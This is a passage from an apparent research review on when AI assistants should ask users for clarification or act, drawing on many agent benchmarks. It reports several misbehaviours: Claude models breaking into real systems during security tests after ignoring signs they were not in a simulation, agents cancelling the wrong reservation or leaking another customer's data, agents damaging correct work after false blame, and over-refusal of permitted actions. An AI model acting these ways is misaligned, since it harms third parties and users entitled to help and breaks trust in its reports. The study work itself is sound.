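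One cause of friction was that the assistant could read a full email when the user had seen only its first line in a notification. When the assistant then offered to schedule a meeting mentioned in the email, the offer made little sense to the user, who went to read the email before deciding. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from the weakest model. Grice's account predicts this problem when one party relies on background that the other doesn't have.

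Both benchmarks suggest that an assistant should look up information in the user's surroundings before it responds. In the phone tasks, the leading models made about 20 read-only lookups per task and the weakest made 9. In Pei and colleagues' comparison, proprietary models averaged 2.6 rounds of lookups per response and open ones 1.2. But the models that made more lookups were also generally stronger, so the comparison can't show how much the lookups themselves helped.

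Invented situations may also be easier than real ones. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of screen activity, mostly from students. They tested whether models could distinguish moments just before a person turned to an AI for help from similar moments when the person did not. Without extra training, the best model was right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Every model identified the kind of help the person wanted in fewer than 40% of cases.

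Training on 741 examples from real recordings raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62%. One difference between the real and synthetic data is that people turn to an AI in bursts with long gaps between them, while the synthetic users spread their requests far more evenly. All these models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the gap in accuracy is a reason for caution about results from simulated users.

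### What happened when people used them

PRISM's lower rate of unwanted offers, the completed phone tasks, and the higher accuracy in *ProAgentBench* are all gains on benchmarks, in which nobody received help with their own work. This is true even though the recordings in *ProAgentBench* came from real people. It is also true of *ContextAgent* (2025), which uses data from smart glasses and earphones and outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark that its own researchers built.

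The best evidence from actual use comes from programming. Chen and colleagues gave 65 students 20 minutes with a chat assistant that made unprompted suggestions and 20 minutes with one that didn't. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 participants completed one task with an assistant that waited for prompts and two with versions that acted without being prompted. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers worked on their own projects for five days in a JetBrains code editor with unprompted suggestions added.

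| Study | Gain | How people received the help |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 12–18% more tests passed | 80–90% preferred it to ordinary chat, but only 47% did when suggestions came more often |
| Pu and colleagues | No significant difference in completion time; about 19 seconds to take in each response instead of 35 | Of 398 interventions, people used 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive |
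| Kuo and colleagues | 66% said they finished tasks faster; 45 seconds to take in a suggestion instead of 101 | People opened 52% of offers made after they had saved a finished change, but dismissed 62% of those made after they had turned down an AI edit |

The students' gain is the strongest result, but their assistant differed from the ordinary chat assistant in two ways: it could see their code, and it took initiative. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it couldn't see the code, so an assistant that read the code and waited for questions might have helped as much. Pu and colleagues' experiment separates the two changes better, since participants did not rate its three versions significantly differently on awareness of the user's actions. In that experiment, initiative made each exchange quicker but did not measurably speed up the work as a whole. With 18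 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest time saving.

People may have spent less time reading the help because it suited what they were doing at the time, or because they checked it less carefully. Some of Pu and colleagues' participants felt they understood their code less well. Kuo and colleagues measured reading time only for suggestions that developers then accepted or copied. The developers reported working faster, but there was no control group to compare them with, and only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable.

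Some interventions failed because the assistant misread the surroundings. Pu and colleagues' system assumed that programmers who paused weren't thinking hard, when many were. It treated comments in the code as instructions, although one participant wrote them as personal notes. Some people select lines of code out of habit, to keep their place, and the system responded as though they wanted help with those lines.

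### People who would rather start the interaction

Even accurate help can be unwelcome. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (2026) reports that many users with a clear plan didn't need suggestions, and some complained about the effort of checking them one by one. A participant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) liked help with phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas invaded "my territory". That study found no general drop in writers' sense of ownership, but requested and unrequested suggestions appeared side by side, and writers often couldn't tell them apart.

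*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing assistants wait for a request, to preserve the writer's sense of control. Its evaluation included only suggestions that writers had requested, so it can't show how much worse unprompted ones would have been.

An assistant can also lose trust by doing the right thing without permission, even if it tells the user afterwards. Oh and colleagues showed 30 people week-long records of an assistant at work. In one, a user who is learning a language insists on confirming every review session before the assistant adds it to the calendar. On one day the assistant asks first. On another it adds a session in a suitable free slot and then reports what it did. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 points when the change went the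 other way.

This damage may not show up in simulations. In the researchers' simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in 52% of cases. The language models judging it still gave it 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.7 for being understandable. Across all the models tested, the judges' trust scores correlated much more closely with the quality of the work than with whether the assistant had respected the user's limits.

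Letting users choose when they want help is an obvious remedy, but people may not know what they will want. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to make 750 choices between pairs of writing situations. Their choices depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take, and urgency made no difference, yet they ranked urgency as the most important factor. A system built on their stated preferences predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one built on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. That is a small advantage, and neither system was accurate enough to spare writers many unwanted offers. (When during a task an interruption does least harm is a separate question.)

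### When exploring can replace a question

Most requests come from the user, and the assistant can use the surroundings to fill in what a request leaves out. A coding agent rarely needs to ask which test framework a project uses or how it names its files, because the agent can find both in the repository.

Suppose the user asks the agent to add a button that exports customer accounts. The files will show how other exports work and which format they use, but they may not show whether this one should include closed accounts. If two users with different wishes would have left the agent the same files, it can't learn which of them it is working for by reading more of the repository.

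Existing code can also mislead an agent about what the user wants, because the user may have asked for a change to get rid of what the code does now. Shah and colleagues found the same bias towards leaving things alone in preferences inferred from a room. A test in the repository might even require the behaviour that the user is reporting as a bug. *RealSWE* (2026) therefore advises users to state the desired behaviour when they report a bug, and the motivation when they request a feature. If they don't, the agent can ask for the missing information or try to infer it from the repository, though the study's tests didn't let agents ask.

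In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task instructions and measured how well agents performed without it. On one set of tool-using tasks, removing the goal cut the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.80 to 0.40. Removing an input, such as which data source to use, cut it from 0.57 to 0.33. The agents were free to explore in both cases. The researchers think exploration recovered some of the missing inputs, because an answer about an input stayed useful for longer than an answer about the goal. But removing an input still reduced the chance of success by about two-fifths, so exploration only partly replaced an answer. The samples were small.

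A single question can sometimes get the assistant information that the files don't contain. In a case from *SWE-Journey* (2026), a forum administrator who doesn't code reported that attachments displayed incorrectly and old files couldn't be deleted. The fix had to record file locations consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol started with the right approach, but the administrator's vague follow-up messages led it away from the interfaces it needed to use. Claude Opus 5 asked one clarifying question and kept the file locations consistent. Because these are different models, the question may not explain the whole difference.

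## What must an assistant check before it acts on what its tools show?

An agent that explores instead of asking relies on its tools to return what it needs. In the Sophia Silva case, two reservations match the name, but the search may return only one. The agent may then cancel the wrong person's flight, even though everything it read was accurate.

### What the request takes for granted

A user who says "the reservation" presupposes, or takes for granted, that exactly one reservation fits. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, pointed out that a missing presupposition alone rarely makes a remark unacceptable. If someone mentions that Fred's children are asleep, listeners who didn't know Fred had children usually start assuming that he does. Lewis called this accommodation, and said it happens "provided that nobody objects".

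*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) explains when accommodation is reasonable. In one example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he accepts that she does because people normally know whether they have one. A user can't be relied on in the same way about an airline's records. They know about the booking they have in mind, but probably not how many other passengers share the name.

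Sometimes accommodation is impossible. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice gestures towards a corner and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob knows that Alice thinks one woman stands out, but he can't go along with that assumption because he can't tell which of several women she means. An agent that finds two Sophia Silvas has the same problem.

Lewis also argued that "the cat" refers to whichever cat is most salient, such as one dashing about the room, even if the speaker owns another cat in New Zealand. Stalnaker suggests that salience depends on what speaker and hearer both believe. On that account, an agent can't assume the user means a reservation just because it is the only one the search returned, since the user hasn't seen the result.

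### When the agent may act

Zhao and colleagues developed these ideas into a standard for agents. It covers every claim that an action depends on, such as the claim that only one reservation fits the name. Before the user loses the chance to object, each claim must meet one of three conditions:

- Seen: the agent's observations show that the claim is true, as when a search that lists every match returns one.
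- Answered: the agent asked the user about the claim, and the user settled it or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

The agent decides whether its observations establish a claim by considering every state of the records that could have produced them. The claim is established if it is true in all of those states, refuted if it is false in all of them, and open otherwise. For example, a result that shows one reservation but reports a total of two refutes the claim that only one reservation matches. If the tool always returns only the first match, that claim remains open, even when there is only one reservation.

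This standard doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is, so it can conflict with the value-of-information rule. Suppose one name in 100 belongs to two passengers, and the search returns one of their reservations at random. An agent that didn't ask would cancel the wrong flight once in 200 requests. If that mistake is a loss of 50 and asking a question is a loss of 1, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.25, so under the rule the agent shouldn't ask. The standard would still require a question every time, and 99 in 100 would turn out to be unnecessary.

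The strongest reason to accept that burden is that the loss falls partly on the other passenger, who has no say in the decision. If her cancelled flight raises the total loss to 400, the question is worth 2 and both rules require asking it. A search tool that lists every match would remove most of the conflict, because the agent could see when a name was unique and act without asking.

### Why caution alone can't separate the cases

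Zhao and colleagues also prove that a poor search tool limits what any agent can do. If every lookup the agent may use returns the same results whether one reservation matches or two do, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking the user anything.

The proof goes step by step. The agent chooses its first step from the request and its instructions, which are the same in both worlds. If that step is a lookup, the result is also the same, so the agent has the same information when it chooses the next step, and so on until it acts or asks. If the results are only similar, the probability that the agent acts can differ between the worlds by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over records of what happened. That distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of possible records.

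The same limit applies to a warning in the prompt, or to a program that checks each action, because neither has more information than the agent. If a warning lowers the chance of cancelling from 90% to 40% when two reservations match, it must do the same when only one does. The agent can do better only by asking the user or using a lookup whose results differ between the two cases.

### Listed, counted or left out

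To find out what agents do in practice, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva, across 14 domains. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record, one irreversible action, and a system prompt that stated only its role. The researchers varied what the search returned and ran each agent about 80 times per condition. They pooled the results of 36 earlier agents and reported results for three of the newest models separately. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents acted without asking.

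| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, from a tool described as returning only the first match | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
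| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents often acted even when they had noticed the count. Most could report it correctly when the researchers asked, and in at least 85% of the runs in which they acted, several models had first mentioned it in their reasoning. Opening the other record seems to have mattered more. The earlier agents acted in 8% of runs when they opened it and in 74% when they did not.

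The agents chose whether to open the record, so their general caution may explain part of that difference. A comparison within one model, gpt-oss-120b, is more informative. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the other record from 8% to 95%. At high effort, it acted in 3% of runs with two matches, down from 95% at low effort, and still acted in 96% of runs with one match. The newest models opened the other record every time they saw a count.

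When the search gave no sign of another match, the newest models acted almost as often as they did when only one reservation matched. The tool was at fault rather than the models, because its description made it look as if it listed every match. A note that other reservations might match made the models ask, but they asked just as readily when only one reservation existed, acting in 4%, 13% and 6% of those runs.

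A low rate of acting isn't always a sign of good judgement. Mistral Large 3 never acted when it saw a count of two, but it also acted on only 8% of requests with a single listed match. (How often assistants ask in general is a separate question.)

### What a warning in the prompt costs

Zhao and colleagues then added a line to the system prompt instructing agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to report and ask if several records fitted or a record contradicted the user. When the search returned a count of two, the line cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But it also stopped many legitimate actions. When the search listed a single match, these agents' average rate of acting fell from 80% to about 45%.

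Only seven of the 36 agents used the line selectively. For example, gpt-oss-120b still acted in every run with one match but stopped acting when the search counted two. Another 16 agents acted less often in general, even when there was only one match. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, went from acting on 95% of the one-match requests to acting on 5%. With the line, six of the seven selective agents opened the other record in most runs. None of the 16 opened it much more often than before, and some opened it far less.

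When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of others, no agent could use the line selectively, as the proof predicts. The line reduced acting on a single match by more than 20 points for 23 agents, but every agent's rate with two matches stayed within nine points of its rate with one.

### When the user is wrong

A user can also state something that the records contradict. In a separate set of 16 tasks, Zhao and colleagues used requests such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result showed either that the folder was empty or that it held one item. The 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when such a claim was true did so in 95% of those runs. They also acted in 28% of runs when a count showed the claim was false, and in 29% when the result listed the item instead.

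When the user didn't say the folder was empty, the same agents went ahead with deleting it in 67% of runs despite the item inside. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user may well want to delete a folder that isn't empty. The claim that it was empty gave the agents a reason to check, and they opened the folder's contents roughly three times as often.

A false claim about a rival record had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", although the search count was two, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78% among 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single match. One of them, GLM-4.7, opened the other record in 5% of runs, down from 79% without the claim, and acted in 95%, up from 9%. The newest models read both records and never acted.

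The researchers suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records unless those records are in view. The evidence for this is limited because the two sets of tasks also differ in domain and wording. Another difference is that deleting a folder that contains an item clearly contradicts what the user said, while cancelling one of two reservations might turn out to be right.

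Users can be wrong about an agent's own work too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which a user falsely blamed them for a later problem. The workspace contained evidence that the work was correct, but the facts that would settle the matter were out of the agent's reach. The safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Agents instead sometimes damaged it, and did so more often when they had just finished the work than when saved evidence supported it. A check based on live signals reduced the damage by 74% when the researchers replayed the agents' actions. (Records can also be false, particularly when outsiders can plant content in them.)

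Believing a stated premise over the evidence can have serious consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they tended to discount or misread signs that the systems were real. When separate copies of one model examined the tool results one at a time, they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, that model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness, since the model often continued despite strong hints that the systems were real.

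### When the action can be undone

An agent that can undo an action may act on a doubtful claim if it tells the user in time. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 earlier agents, but not with the newest models. They changed the action's description to say it was reversible and added a tool to restore the record. Some agents that had previously held back then acted more often. But 12 agents acted when the search counted two matches, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

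So the undo tool made these agents bolder without making them open about their assumptions. An agent can also disclose a doubt too late. When cancellation was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs where it had already cancelled one. Such a disclosure is honest but doesn't meet the standard, because the user can no longer object.

### Two customers with the same name

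Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations. Its retail version has a tool that looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. The flaw doesn't affect the published results, because no two customers in the benchmark share both a name and a zip code.

In each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a double of the customer to the database, with the same name and zip code but a different street. They tested 13 earlier agents, with another language model playing the user. When the double came first in the database, agents changed the wrong customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether they had the right account. They revealed some of the double's data in more than 90% of conversations. Of the newest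 models, Claude Opus 5.5 made such a change or payment in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in seven. Neither did so when the tool returned both customers.

The next table compares four versions of the tool for the 13 earlier agents, with a simulated user who knows their street address. Where the order of customers affects the result, the percentages are averages over both orders.

| Customer lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the double's data | Completed the task |
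|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no double | – | – | 66.0 |
| Returns the first match | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Returns every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Returns every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Asks for the street if several customers match | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Listing every match made wrong changes rarer but gave the agent access to both profiles, and the agent often passed on information from the wrong one. Partly hiding the house numbers created another leak, because agents read out the candidates' street names to let the user choose. This revealed the double's street in 64% of the conversations the researchers could check.

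The last version, which the researchers call a street check, returns no account until the user supplies a street that matches one. The zeros follow from that design if the user is truthful and knows their street. Agents also completed about as many tasks as they did without a double, which is a more informative result. The check still needs proper authentication alongside it, since it would also let in anyone else who knew the customer's name, zip code and street. The researchers didn't test it with users who lied or had forgotten the address.

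### Questions that can't settle the matter

Asking the user helps only if the answer can distinguish the records. In 59 of the 87 original tasks, the simulated user knew only a name and zip code, which matched both customers. With those original users and a tool that returned both customers, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in 86 conversations. In 67 of these, the agent had already questioned which account was right, and in 36 of those 67, the user had confirmed the agent's choice. The simulated users often picked an email address that the agent had offered, even though they didn't know their own.

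In the same way, a user who has barely looked may say yes to "Is this your booking?" Asking for the flight number or travel date would be better, provided the two reservations differ in that detail and the agent doesn't reveal the answer first.

A stricter policy doesn't solve the problem if it leaves the user no way to comply. Zhao and colleagues noted in every search result that other customers might match, and added a rule that such a result didn't identify the user. Users had to give a detail that singled out one account, such as an email address, but the simulated users had no such detail. Opus and Sol stopped changing the wrong account, but together they completed only two tasks, compared with 67 of 80 without the rule when no other customer in the database matched the user.

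### Where to put the check

Developers can build the check into the agent instead. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studied cases in which an agent picks the right tool but the wrong target, such as emailing the wrong Alex. On 60 deliberately ambiguous tasks, agents built to act directly never chose the wrong tool but acted on the wrong target in 24–26% of runs. The researchers then added a check before each action. For example, the agent couldn't send an email until it had matched "Alex" to one person. If several people remained plausible, it had to ask or hold back.

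The gate eliminated wrong targets in these tests, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed directly. It can only compare the candidates a search returns, so if the contacts tool returns one Alex and omits the other, the gate will not detect the ambiguity.

The tool is therefore the better place to start when it might omit a match. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools, including many built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Among the MCP and agent-toolkit tools that limit how many results they return, 40% gave no sign that more existed. In most of those cases, the underlying service reported that there were more results, but the tool's developer had dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten results, so they would still list both Sophia Silvas, but they are more likely to cause trouble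 with a common surname or a large mailbox.

Even a clear sign that more results exist may not prompt an assistant to fetch them. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs of coding agents whose tools returned long results in chunks. The agents never asked for a second chunk and went on to their next step. In the reservation tests, by contrast, the newest models always opened the other record. The difference may come from the models or from the tasks, since a coding agent can often carry on with the first useful file it finds.

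*Agents Don't Paginate* recommends ranking results so that the item the agent needs comes first. This works for finding a file but is risky for a cancellation, because a good first result gives the agent less reason to check whether another record also matches. Before an irreversible action, the tool should list all the records that could match or, if the agent shouldn't see them all, request a detail that distinguishes them.

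### Facts about permission

Once an agent has found the right record, it must still check whether it is allowed to change it. A payment might go to the right supplier and still exceed the user's authorised limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, tested ten models on 300 pairs of tasks in which the same request was permitted in one version and prohibited in the other. They then removed from the ordinary tool results some of the facts that determined whether the request was permitted, but everything left in the results was true.

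If the removed facts were the only visible difference between the two versions, the agent could no longer tell them apart, so the same limit applied as with the reservations. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with an audit tool that returned all the missing facts if the agent asked for them. All ten models took fewer prohibited actions when they had access to the tool, but they differed in how often they used it, and some still acted wrongly after they had the facts.

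Scoring the pairs together shows whether a model used the evidence. To pass a pair, a model had to consult the audit tool, hold back in the prohibited version and complete the task in the permitted one. A model that always refuses would never take a prohibited action, but it would fail every pair. Zhang and colleagues found that the model most resistant to missing evidence did not have the best paired score. Some models that completed many permitted tasks also often took prohibited actions, even when the ordinary tools showed them every relevant fact.

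Agents can also miss facts that are available without a special tool. *ACCORD* (2026), which analysed failures of an agent running on the older GPT-5-mini, describes agents that find the right note or document but guess what it contains instead of opening it, then act on the guess. In the London example, an agent might find the employer's travel policy, assume from its title that it allows prepaid rooms, and book one. Reading the policy would take one lookup and require nothing from the user.

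## Do current assistants ask when they should?

Sometimes an assistant still lacks information it needs after reading everything its tools can show it, so it has to notice what is missing and ask. To test whether it does, researchers usually remove something from a complete request and have a second language model that knows the missing part play the user. A good test also includes requests that need no question, since an assistant that always asked would otherwise get full marks.

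### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six coding models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. It used 500 bug reports from real Python projects, each detailed enough for a programmer to act on. GPT-4o shortened every report to a summary that left out most of the code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions from the full report and the locations of the files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't in either, it said it didn't have that information.

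Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions. The researchers then gave them a random mix of full and shortened reports and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The neutral prompt said the model could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was critical to success. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of shortened reports on which a model asked nothing, and "needless" is the percentage of full reports on which it asked a question.

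| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under the stronger prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones. Sonnet 3.5, Haiku and Llama missed fewer necessary questions but asked more needless ones. DeepSeek asked less even though the prompt urged it to ask more, and Qwen never asked. Only questions in the first three turns counted, so a model that would have asked later was recorded as not asking. But real incomplete bug reports usually keep some code or an error message, which probably makes their gaps harder to notice than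 the ones in this test.

In a separate experiment, the prompt required the models to ask questions, and every model fixed more bugs than it had from the shortened reports alone, by as much as 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while Llama reached 54% of its own. The quality of the questions explains part of that difference. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. Llama asked two or three general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen asked six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. When the user told it which files to change, Qwen often searched for them anyway.

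### Gaps that appear partway through the work

Many gaps in a request show up only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps. Half are coding tasks and half ask for a database query. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task and checked that an agent couldn't fill them by searching or guessing. One task asks about "quick pit stops", but the database doesn't define "quick". Other tasks contain contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

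An older Llama model played the human colleague. It supplied a missing fact only if the agent's question targeted one of the planned gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The score combines recall, which is the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision, which is the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score penalises both missed gaps and unnecessary questions. An agent that covered four of five gaps but asked 50 questions would score below 15%, because its precision would be only 8%.

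The table gives percentages for the database tasks first, then the coding tasks. A model counts as completing a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions on target | Completed with all the facts | Completed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14 / 24 | 55 / 57 | 86 / 67 | 5 / 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 / 27 | 54 / 52 | 86 / 67 | 17 / 1 |
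| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 / 36 | 36 / 48 | 89 / 85 | 35 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 / 35 | 54 / 26 | 91 / 69 | 39 / 9 |

These models, from early 2026, missed most of the gaps in the coding tasks, and between 43% and 74% of the questions they asked were off target. Some of those questions may have been sensible ones that the annotators hadn't planned for. Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps are harder to detect in coding because a model can always fall back on common engineering practice and so miss that a particular project needs something else.

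An agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task, so it could ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks. The completion rates in the last column therefore make the asking look worse than it was. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of asking about each gap in a database task, independently of the others, it would ask about all of an average task's 3.8 gaps in about 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to the 39% it scored.

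### Asking too much

On other benchmarks, some models ask more than they need to. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of long tasks from three existing benchmarks by deleting one or two pieces of information from each. They ran agents on these versions to see whether the deletions mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, and sometimes or always worked out the missing information on others. A language model that knew the deleted text played the user, and told the agent to use its best judgement about anything else.

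These are the results for 100 tasks in which agents had to use a variety of software tools:

| Model | Questions per run | Completed without asking (%) | Completed when it could ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 47 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | 39 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 | 46 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 44 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 42 | 74 |

GPT-5.2 asked roughly twice as many questions as the Claude models for the same improvement. A language model reviewed the runs and flagged excessive asking in 38% of those where GPT-5.2 asked a question. But asking helped GPT-5.2 on coding tasks, where it asked in 81% of runs and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its coding runs and did not improve, although it started higher, at 79%. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on the task and on how much each question burdens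 the user, which the study did not measure.

The researchers did test whether a model takes that cost into account when someone mentions it. They added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's prompt and counted its questions over 300 runs:

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in partial-credit score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
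| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Asking the waiting user 80 more questions added only 2.3 points. Asking the busy user 62 fewer lost 6.6 points, so the model was skipping questions it needed to ask. It still chose fairly well which ones to skip, since it asked least often when the user was busy and it could work out the missing information itself.

The kind of information that is missing also matters. Without asking, Opus 4.5 completed 92% of a small set of tasks that lacked background, such as the meaning of jargon or the identity of a recipient, and asking didn't help. It completed 37% of tasks that lacked a constraint such as a threshold, and 78% when it could ask. In another test, agents could do worse when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase like "the file" than when it was deleted, because they often guessed confidently at what the phrase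 meant. A user who asks for "my usual hotel" instead of naming it is also using a vague phrase.

### After the user replies

An assistant also has to know when to stop asking. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, collected 1,020 unclear requests, such as "Help me write a report", many of them written by language models. Each came with a clarifying question and six versions of the user's reply. If the reply was precise, or the user refused to say more, the model should answer. If the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, it should ask again. The researchers tested ten models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often five of them made the right choice after four of the six types of reply.

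| Model | Precise reply (%) | Vague reply (%) | Contradictory reply (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 92 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 82 | 82 | 41 |
| o3 | 56 | 73 | 68 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 37 | 42 | 73 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. That is true of the small Qwen model, but Sonnet 4.5 both answered too soon and asked too much. It answered a quarter of the original requests without asking anything, yet asked another question after 63% of precise replies and 64% of refusals. Some of the extra questions may have been reasonable, because a user who has named the topic of a report hasn't said how long it should be, but asking again after a refusal is harder to defend.

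They also report that accuracy falls sharply between the first decision and the second. Much of that fall seems to come from the scoring, which appears to count a conversation as correct only when both decisions are. Sonnet 4.5 was right 75% of the time on each decision, but its reported second-turn score is 56%, the product of the two rates. The other models' scores fit the same pattern.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

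A model that doesn't ask may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* separates these possibilities using 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 are ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. Ten old models, from the period of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, answered the questions, and another model checked whether each response included a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

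| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Called clear questions ambiguous (%) | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-4.1 recognised three-quarters of the ambiguous questions when the prompt asked it to look for ambiguity, but it asked for clarification on fewer than one in 200 when the prompt told it to answer. The paper's explanation is that training rewards answers people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. The difference between the prompts must also have contributed.

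The second column shows that the models were worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than the first column suggests. GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked 434 useful questions and 220 needless ones. Qwen2.5-14B's judgements were almost worthless, because it called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous at nearly the same rate. These models would have needed to judge ambiguity better as well as act on their judgements more often.

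The models also noticed some kinds of ambiguity better than others. Compared with human annotators, they too often attributed ambiguity to people or things that share a name, and too rarely to unclear scope. The answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle, but a model that only looks for shared names will miss that ambiguity.

Newer models also carry on after recognising a problem. HiL-Bench used a language model to sort failures by cause, and one category covered how well the agent judged its own position. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in that category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models, by contrast, rarely noticed that anything was missing.

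### What more context does to asking

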